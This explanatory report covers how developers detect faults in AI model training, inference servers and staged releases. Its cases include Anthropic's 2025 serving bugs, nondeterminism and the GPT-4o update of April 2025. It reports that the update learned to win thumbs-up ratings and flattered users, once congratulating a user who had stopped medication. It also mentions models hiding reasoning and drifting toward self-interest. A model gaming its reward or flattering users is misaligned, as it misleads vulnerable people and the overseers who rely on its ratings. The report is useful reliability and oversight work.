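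Ziegler and colleagues could also have used one of their earlier experiments as a trial run. To study their method, they had replaced the human labelers with a program that rated how positive a text was, and trained a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They could estimate the best achievable result mathematically and compare the model with it. Repeating this experiment after every reorganization of the code would probably have exposed the flipped sign before people rated any text, as long as the experiment used the same faulty code as the training with human labelers.

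To test for leaked reasoning, an engineer keeps an answer fixed, replaces the reasoning before it and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code depends on the reasoning. Redwood Research proposed this test and also suggested that someone read the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are affected, that sample has a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.01% are affected, the chance is only about 1%, and raising it to 95% would require reading about 30,000 episodes. Running the automated test on every type of training task is better, because a faulty type then gets checked however rarely it appears in the run.

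Redwood Research speculates that a process of this kind would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It also guesses that many groups at Anthropic built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, Anthropic needed a single owner for the reward code as much as it needed better tests. That owner should also review changes that aren't supposed to affect behavior, since the 2019 bug came from reorganizing code. Reviewing each change separately isn't enough, because reward changes can interact, as OpenAI suspected after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025.

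Spot checks are slow to catch small hardware errors. If a chip corrupts one step in 1,000 and the team repeats one step in 100 on another machine, catching the fault will take about 100,000 steps on average. Both machines must also add numbers in the same order, or their results will differ even when both are healthy.

An overnight alert is of little use unless it can pause the run or wake someone who can. Pausing a small experiment for a false alarm costs little, but pausing 16,000 chips for eight hours costs about $256,000, assuming $2 per chip per hour. Companies may therefore hesitate to let every labeler stop a large run. They could instead have a labeler's complaint wake an engineer, and pause the run automatically only for extreme readings, such as a sudden collapse in human ratings.

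After pausing training, the team can return to a checkpoint if it kept one from before the error began. If a fault went unnoticed for weeks, every recent checkpoint may contain the damage. Starting the next model from scratch may not remove the damage either. Redwood Research warns that if developers train a successor on an affected model's reasoning, the successor may also learn to leave things out.

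## Finding faults in the systems that serve a model

A correctly trained model can give bad answers if the hardware or software that runs it has a fault. Retesting the model on a machine without the fault won't reveal the problem, because the model hasn't changed. Engineers have to look in the inference stack, where many techniques that speed up answers can also change their content.

### How a server produces an answer

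*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes the layout of a large inference platform at Microsoft. A gateway receives each request, a load balancer picks a server for it, and an inference engine on that server runs the model.

The engine first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores the intermediate results in a cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache to avoid reprocessing the earlier text.

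Generating tokens for one user at a time would leave most of a chip idle, so the engine groups requests into a batch and adds one token to each answer at every step. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a server handling ten requests produced 845 tokens per second. An eleventh request raised the total to 931, so each user still received about 85 tokens per second.

Large models also don't fit on one chip. Anthropic splits each Claude model across tens of chips or more, which have to combine their results to find the most probable next tokens. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software then chooses among them. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it chooses at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after discarding the least likely tokens. Claude's software keeps just enough of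 the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. If "Paris" has a probability of 90%, "Lyon" has 9.5% and thousands of other tokens share the rest, a 99% threshold leaves only "Paris" and "Lyon".

Nearly every stage of serving a model has a faster version that can alter the answer. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer digits, which saves memory but rounds every calculation. An approximate search for the most probable tokens is faster than an exact one. Engineers accept these shortcuts when the effect is too small to matter, but a bug can make the effect much larger.

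### Three overlapping faults in Claude

The Claude serving faults of August and September 2025 involved routing, token probabilities and token selection.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted token probabilities | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
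| Compiler fault in token selection | Haiku 3.5 | 26 August to 4 September |
| | Possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 26 August (Opus 3 until 12 September) |

The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for prompts of up to a million tokens. Anthropic did not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing caused more short requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

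Faults in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, a user who sends 45 has a 30% chance of at least one failure, but will rarely have more than two. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", however, meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

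The second fault came from an incorrect setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimization meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. This produced obvious syntax errors in code as well as the stray Thai and Chinese characters.

Anthropic had found part of the problem by the end of August. In its first notice, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 to an update to the inference stack. This was probably the same fault that corrupted the probabilities, since the dates match. If so, Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text for about five days after Anthropic had repaired Opus 4.1.

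### How a workaround hid the compiler fault

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude's software calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but part of the TPU is designed for 32-bit numbers, so the compiler was allowed to convert some operations to 32 bits to save time.

Extra precision can cause problems when only some operations use it. As a simplified example, suppose one operation records the top token's probability as 0.3990, while another rounds it to 0.3984, the nearest value that the 16-bit format can store. If the program keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.3990, it will discard the top token.

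In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers traced the problem to mixed-precision arithmetic. On 26 August they deployed a rewrite of the token selection code that fixed the problem, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

But the workaround had also hidden a separate bug in an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens. It may make mistakes among the least probable of those k, which should hardly matter because the software rarely picks them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, it returned completely wrong results and could miss the most probable token.

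The bug was hard to reproduce. Its behavior depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. The same code also gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic switched to an exact search and moved some other operations to 32 bits. It had used the approximation because the exact search was too slow, but found during the investigation that this was no longer true. Measuring the exact search again from time to time would have taken little effort, and might have led Anthropic to drop the approximation before it did any damage.

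### Why the investigation took weeks

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. The early complaints had looked like normal variation in user feedback. Once there were three faults, each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's load balancing change, which seemed routine.

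Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users reported. A fault that affects 0.8% of answers can lower a test score by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation between test runs. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a corrupted token breaks a program, a coding agent may see the error message and repair it. The evaluation then records a success, although a user would have waited longer and paid for more tokens.

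Privacy rules also slowed the work. They limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers had fewer bad answers to study.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live servers. When users complained about Claude Code again in spring 2026, Anthropic immediately ruled out the inference layer. This suggests its checks had improved, although the company did not describe how it ruled the layer out.

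OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes and no single large one. OpenAI evaluated Codex on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and removed those machines. A fault in constrained sampling, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that its output fits a required format, made some answers switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. This symptom resembled the stray characters in Claude's answers but had a different cause, so engineers can't identify a fault from its symptom alone.

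The Codex team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. Sixty independent switches can be set in about a billion billion combinations, far too many to test. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers, which made employees more likely to run into the faults customers see.

### What usually breaks in an inference service

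Most serious incidents are easier to explain. Ranganathan and colleagues classified all 156 high-severity incidents on the Microsoft platform from April to June 2025. When they relabeled a sample of 31, about 90% of the labels matched the originals.

| Class of failure | Incidents | Share | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
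| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Faulty deployment templates, bad machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or incorrect request headers |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during releases, gaps in alerts |

In 48% of incidents, staff took no action beyond monitoring, usually because the fault was temporary or corrected itself. Another 28% needed an urgent change to code or configuration, which was the slowest remedy because engineers had to validate it. Staff added capacity in 10% of cases, restarted machines in 9% and rerouted traffic in about 4%. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control in April and more than 49 hours in May. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend automating restarts, rerouting and capacity decisions.

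If a server sends nothing until a long answer is complete, the connection may time out first. Sending the answer in pieces as the model generates it keeps the connection open. After Microsoft introduced measures of this kind, one customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72% to 0.47% between February and March 2025.

Wrong answers are nearly absent from this record. Only about five of the 156 incidents involved invalid output caused by a configuration mistake, whereas 74% produced a general server error. Automatic monitoring found 74% of the incidents before customers reported them. The record probably understates how often wrong answers occur, because it includes an incident only after an alert or a complaint, and a server that returns a garbled answer may not report an error.

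*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) found that more than 35% of reported bugs in five engines had symptoms other than a crash. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the study covered 929 bugs with 28 types of root cause. It also cites an analysis in which existing tests had missed most inference bugs.

*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving engines. All of the bugs had lowered output quality without producing an error message. About 31% came from the engine's general code, 26% from the code for particular models, 24% from the low-level routines that run on the chips, and 19% from rounding.

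One vLLM bug cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on a standard benchmark. In one example, the model correctly totaled a sandwich order at $29 on the reference software but gave $100 on vLLM. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause in the code that controls which earlier words the model attends to.

Ekka, the tool that Gu and colleagues built, automates the search for such bugs. It runs the same prompt through the suspect engine and a slower reference version, and an AI agent matches up the corresponding components. At each component, the tool calculates

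error ratio = suspect engine's distance from the precise result ÷ reference version's distance from the precise result

The precise result comes from running the reference version with more digits. Suppose ordinary rounding puts the reference version off by 0.010 at some component. If the suspect engine is off by 0.012, the ratio of the two errors is 1.2 and rounding can explain it. If it is off by 0.5, the ratio is 50 and there is probably a bug. Ekka looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. It found the cause on the first attempt in 80% of test cases, at about $30 each on average. But it needs a correct reference version. It also covers only bugs in the model's code and the chip routines, so it would not have found Claude's routing fault.

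### Why identical questions can get different answers

At temperature zero, the same question should always get the same answer, but on most services it doesn't. As in training, the order in which a chip adds numbers can slightly change the result. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny change can affect which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

A model can answer the same prompt differently depending on how many other people are using the service, because the number of requests in a batch can change how the chip does its sums. When a batch contains few requests, the chip may split one long sum among several cores to keep them busy and then add the partial results. When it contains many, each core can do a whole sum. Horace He identified this cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines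 in September 2025. He also tested the common explanation that the variation arises because a chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. The test did not support it, since repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time.

He also asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After he rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

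The variation can also affect measured accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the batch size and the number and type of chips. This happened even though the software always chose the most probable token. The problem persists, and according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), it is large enough to undermine benchmark results.

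Different wording is usually harmless to the user, since neither description of Feynman's birthplace is wrong. But it makes faults harder to find, because when two servers give different answers, an engineer can't immediately tell whether one is broken. If answers are repeatable, any difference shows that something has changed.

Repeatable answers are slower to produce. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers in the ordinary way. Generating them repeatably took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some improvement. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's repeatable mode reduced output by 24% to 36% when it processed large sets of requests. The mode also slowed every request in a batch if even one had to be repeatable. One such request among 11 cut output from 931 tokens per second to about 415.

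Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the usual way and then recalculates them in groups of fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. If a recalculated token differs, the system discards the tokens after it and continues from the corrected one. It recalculates tokens only for requests that need repeatable answers. In the same test of 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second. These results come from a model with 8 billion parameters, so the slowdown may differ for the largest models. A provider could use such a method for its test requests and leave ordinary traffic at nearly full speed.

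### Comparing tokens across hardware

A provider that runs one model on several kinds of chip can give each kind the same text and compare the results. Comparing finished answers doesn't work well. When Gond and colleagues ran the same requests alone and in batches, the two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens but had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

A better test gives both systems the same fixed text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token at each position. If one system gives the top token a probability of 0.399 and the other gives it 0.398, the difference is probably rounding. If the second system has dropped that token, it has a fault. The test should cover many batch sizes, since the approximate top-k bug appeared only at some of them, and should run with debugging tools off.

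Engineers also need to know how much healthy systems differ from one another. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compared a standard setup with a rerun of the same setup, different serving software, one chip instead of eight, and an older type of chip. Comparisons like these show how much variation is normal, so that a check doesn't raise an alarm at every rounding difference.

The model's input needs checking too. Tibo says the Codex team compared the exact tokens that several months of software versions had sent to the model. The team found two extra line breaks around the tool description, and further analysis showed that the line breaks did no harm.

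### Checking live servers

Laboratory tests that bypass the live router can't detect routing errors. A provider can instead send questions with known answers through the same path as its customers' requests. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, the provider would need about 375 such questions for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Each question has to start a new conversation, because sticky routing would otherwise send them all to the same server. If a wrong server gave a bad answer only one time in ten, the provider would need about 3,750 questions for the same chance of seeing one.

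The provider can also check for routing faults more directly, by comparing the length of each request with the type of server that handled it and raising an alert when short requests go to servers meant for very long ones. This doesn't require judging the answers or having anyone read a conversation.

Automated checks for unexpected characters have the same privacy advantage. Anthropic added such checks to its release process after the corruption fault. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* lists other signs of trouble, including repeated passages, abnormal lengths and incoherence. A check for Thai characters has to exempt requests for Thai translation. It would also miss many errors like those from the compiler fault, which made the software pick less probable tokens that may still be ordinary English words.

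### Comparing hosts of the same model

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, many companies can host it, and customers can compare the results. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of 29 providers offered at least one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Services that sold the same model differed in speed, maximum prompt length and how they reported errors. The researchers work for a company that measures such services and routes requests among them, so the company benefits if hosts differ. They did not measure answer quality.

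Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes tests for finding faults in copies of its open Kimi models that other companies host. The tests check whether a copy calls tools in the right situations and formats the calls correctly. They also include mathematics problems that require long answers, which expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. If a fault corrupts one token in 10,000, it will affect about 1% of 100-token answers but 63% of 10,000-token answers. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it competes with the hosts it tests, but it has published most of the tests for others to run.

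Customers can also check a host against their own copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) calculates how probable the host's answers are under the model the host claims to use. Too many very improbable answers suggest the host is running something else. The method allows for legitimate differences in settings, which can cause false alarms even when they are small. For example, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), one statistical test flagged a host that turned out to be omitting the space at the start of each answer.

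Outsiders can't run a copy of a closed model such as Claude, but they can compare the platforms that sell it. Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's service and 0.18% on Amazon's, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected only Anthropic's service. When misrouting began, it affected 0.8% of requests on Anthropic's service, and the difference between platforms would have been very hard to detect. By 31 August, a customer who sent the same few hundred coding tasks to all three platforms might have seen that the problem was in Anthropic's servers, not the model.

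## Testing a change and releasing it in stages

Several of the faults in Claude's servers in 2025 arrived with an ordinary change, such as a new setting or a rewritten piece of code. A release procedure gives a company several chances to stop a bad change before it reaches every user. Companies arrange the steps differently, but the airline could use this version for its assistant:

| Step | What happens | Who may stop the release | Evidence for stopping |
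|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Old and new versions attempt the same test tasks | The engineer who owns the tests | A drop too large to be chance, or any failure on a required safety test |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff use the new version | The lead tester | A described problem, even without a number |
| Canary release | A small share of traffic gets the change for a few hours | Monitoring software or the engineer on duty | More errors or delays than in the rest of the traffic |
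| Controlled comparison | Randomly chosen users get the new version for days | The product's owner | Worse results on measures chosen beforehand |
| Waiting period | The share of users stays fixed | The engineer on duty or the head of customer support | Slow faults, or a cluster of similar complaints |
| Wider release | The share grows in steps | The engineer on duty | Any of the problems above |
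| Rollback | Everyone returns to the old version | The engineer on duty, without asking permission | Serious harm, even if nobody knows the cause |

Conditions become more realistic at each step, but a bad change also reaches more customers.

### How many tasks it takes to detect a drop

Suppose the current assistant completes 70% of tasks and the new version completes 67%. If the airline tries each version on 100 tasks, the worse version will come out ahead about 30% of the time. The number of tasks needed for a dependable answer is

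tasks per version ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two success rates. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real drop of this size (80% power). For 70% and 67%, the airline needs about 3,760 independent tasks per version.

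A fault that affects only some requests is much harder to detect. Claude's 2025 routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests. If a fault affects that share and lowers those requests' success rate from 70% to 60%, the overall rate falls only to 69.92%. Detecting that drop takes about 5.15 million tasks per version. If the airline tests only the kind of request that the fault affects, it needs about 350 per version. Averaging over all requests makes the drop 125 times smaller, and the number of tasks needed grows roughly with the square of that factor.

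A hundred targeted tests of 350 tasks each would therefore need only 35,000 tasks per version. It is hard to know what to target, but engineers can start from what the change touches, such as long prompts, resumed sessions or a particular language. They should expect about five false alarms from 100 tests at 5% significance, and use new tasks to rerun any test that raises an alarm.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

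The airline needs fewer tasks to detect a drop if both versions attempt the same ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* shows that only the tasks on which the two versions get different results help reveal a drop. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 65 that used to succeed now fail and 35 that used to fail now succeed. If the versions were equally good, each of those 100 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and 65 or more would be new failures only about once in 570 tries. An engineer who compared only the totals, 700 successes before and 670 after, would expect equally good versions to show a drop that large about 7% of the time.

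If a tenth of the tasks change result, the airline needs about 870 tasks to detect the three-point drop instead of 3,760. The saving is usually smaller for two unrelated models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that running both models on the same tasks cut the number needed by a median factor of 2.15. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, assuming the models are moderately similar. Even with these savings, the average is impractical for detecting a rare fault. With a tenth of results changing, detecting the 0.8% fault would still take about 1.2 million tasks.

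*When LLMs get significantly worse*, a paper by Amazon researchers, also recommends removing tasks whose results are unlikely to change. Doing so cut one benchmark by almost half and kept most of the informative tasks. The airline should still run the easy tasks occasionally, because a serious bug may break something that every earlier version got right.

### What a good score can hide

Test tasks may be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. If every version fails the broken tasks, a drop in pass rate from 70% to 67% on the sound tasks becomes a drop from 49% to 46.9% across all tasks. Detecting that smaller drop takes about 8,900 tasks per version if each version is tested on a separate set.

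Automatic grading can also accept work that a person would reject. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes, and the maintainers would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. They could reject a change for reasons such as poor code quality or damage to other parts of the program. Hands-on testing can find such problems because the tester doesn't have to predict them first.

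A single overall score can hide a change in one kind of behavior. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The models became more self-interested and more willing to carry out harmful requests, but an overall score across all the questions would not have shown this.

One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until at least three quarters of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A company that lets customers adjust a model's reasoning should therefore test each setting. Kaplan also recommends first comparing a model with itself, since any difference found there is noise.

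### Canary releases and controlled comparisons

A canary release sends a small share of traffic (the canary) to a changed version for a limited time, while the rest (the control) stays on the old version. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails on 20% of its requests and gets 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate is then only 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary noise, so the monitoring has to count errors separately for each version. A 30-minute canary uses less than 1% of the four-week error budget for a 99.9% target, while releasing the same version to everyone for that long would use about 15%.

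Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* says a canary release is meant to find obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in crashes. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of requests takes about 2,900 requests in each group. A 1% canary on a service with 10 million requests a day would receive that many in under an hour. The same canary would need about 26 days to detect the 0.08-point drop from the rare fault, even if someone could grade every answer. Giving the new version to half of all users would shorten this to about a day, but all of those users would have a faulty product.

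Even so, the obvious faults are worth catching. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to *Canary analysis* by Davidovich and Chamley.

A controlled comparison, or A/B test, is used to find smaller differences by randomly assigning each user to one of two versions over a longer period. Comparing this week's users with last week's is less reliable, because people may use a service differently on weekends or holidays. Google also warns that an answer from the canary version can change what a user requests next, and that request may go to the control version. An AI company can avoid this by keeping each user on one version.

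Checking the results every day and stopping as soon as they look bad, as teams are often tempted to do, makes false alarms more likely. If the versions are equally good and a team tests each day's results separately at 5% significance, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days. Kotawala found that using a method that allows continuous checking roughly doubled the threshold for calling a difference real.

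A company can also send copies of real requests to the new version and discard its answers, so no customer sees a bad one. If the new version is an agent, it must use simulated tools during the test. Otherwise, an airline's agent might pay a refund that the current version has already paid.

### Waiting periods and rollback

Some faults take time to appear. A bug that affects only conversations resumed after an hour can't show up in a 30-minute canary, however much traffic the canary receives. During a waiting period, or soak period, engineers keep the release at a fixed size to give such faults time to appear and complaints time to arrive.

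Frequent releases leave little time to test each version before the next. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists new versions of Claude Code on both 17 and 18 April 2026. At that pace, testing each version for a week before full release would put about seven in use at once, and Google strongly advises testing only one canary at a time. A team can instead release minor fixes quickly, such as the crash fix of 18 April, and test changes to the model's instructions or reasoning for longer.

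Rollback is fastest when the old version is still running. Google describes keeping two complete copies of a service so that engineers can switch traffic back almost immediately. This doubles the hardware needed, which may cost too much for a very large model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that passed its formal tests, but the company had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily).

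For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

However, the model had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI used those same ratings as one of the measures in its A/B test. So a larger test would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

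Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI says their concern was mainly about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review.

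The company had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its published rules for model behavior discouraged flattery. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. In one simple version, testers ask the model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the opinion changes the answer. If the opinion changed 10% of the old model's answers and 20% of the new one's, about 200 questions per model would be enough to detect the difference.

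OpenAI's managers gave more weight to the good numbers than to the testers' unease and went ahead with the release. At the time, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and invented facts were used mainly to track progress. OpenAI's public account does not say who authorized the release, a question raised in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

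The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. Georgetown Law cites a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the user for speaking the truth. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the update was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

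OpenAI monitored the GPT‑4o update for two days, but only after releasing it to all users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the company had held the rollout at 5% for those two days, the update would have reached at most about 25 million of them. OpenAI would have received fewer complaints, but probably enough to recognize the problem.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem, because the older version also flattered users. OpenAI returned to a late-March version called GG, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A company that bundles many improvements into one update can't easily remove a single bad effect.

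Under the new rules, problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a launch even if the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results are good. OpenAI also promised sycophancy tests, an optional early trial for volunteers, and public notice of small updates. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that nobody outside the company had been able to verify the changes. The rule about testers' judgment may also be hard to sustain, since somebody will dislike the tone of almost any update. As a compromise, an objection could pause the release until the team has built a targeted test for it. In this case, a test of 200 questions might have resolved the objection in a day.

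### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The three faults in Claude Code began and ended at different times and affected different requests, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | What tests had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly weaker results, much shorter waits |
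| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No fault |
| Limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | No drop in several weeks of testing |

Anthropic's tests had correctly predicted the effect of lower reasoning effort, and the company announced the change inside the product, but it misjudged how much users would mind. Relying on average results may have contributed to this mistake. Suppose medium effort lowers the success rate by one percentage point on routine tasks and by 15 points on the hardest tenth. The average drop is only 2.4 points, but a programmer who uses the assistant only for the hardest tasks sees a drop of 15. Anthropic has since set the default effort to high for most models and to a still higher level for Opus 4.7.

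The deletion bug was a coding error. Claude Code stores recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires after an hour without activity, so a returning user would pay to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic hoped to reduce that cost by deleting old reasoning, but the bug repeated the deletion on every later request, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the assistant was using a tool, the assistant lost even its reasoning from the current turn. The repeated deletions also kept invalidating the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

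The brevity instruction went out on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so users couldn't easily tell which of the two had changed the assistant's behavior. The 3% drop appeared on only one evaluation, and when engineers test several lines on several evaluations, some drops will occur by chance. But this one appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the line was also easy, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to justify it.

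### How the bug passed human and automated review

The deletion bug got past reviewers, tests and Anthropic's own staff partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and automated tests seldom include an idle period that long.

Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One, run only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

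Reviewers also saw only part of the code. The error arose from the way Claude Code, the company's programming interface and the model's reasoning feature worked together, and their code was in more than one repository. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change and all the relevant repositories, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

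A simple targeted test would have caught the bug. An engineer could set the program's clock forward by an hour, send three more messages, and check that the third request still contained the reasoning from the first. This needs no statistics, because the right answer is the same every time. The test would need to use the customers' settings, though, or one of the experiments might hide the bug again. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public version and has promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable.

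### Users' criticism of Anthropic's response

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's replies than about the faults. In mid-April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, attributed the complaints to the lower default effort and to "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason (Fortune, 2026). When a reporter asked about the complaints, Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post in which Cherny told users how to change the effort setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). The company fixed the deletion bug on 10 April but did not publish its full explanation until 23 April.

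*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that users said they felt "gaslit" and that some canceled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs a security company, welcomed Anthropic's explanation but called the month's delay "crummy". Others suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save money. Anthropic acknowledged that its infrastructure was stretched, but said that the faults had specific technical causes and that it never intentionally degrades its models. Two of the three changes did reduce computation per user, which makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't show that Anthropic accepted worse answers on purpose.

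InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* collected more practical objections. One commenter wanted notice whenever the standing instructions change. Another pointed out that a person can see and correct a bad answer, whereas an automated pipeline may pass it through three more tasks before anyone notices. A Reddit user found instructions about brevity still in place after Anthropic announced their removal. The phrases this user quoted differ from the two limits on word count, so Anthropic may have removed those limits and left other advice to be brief.

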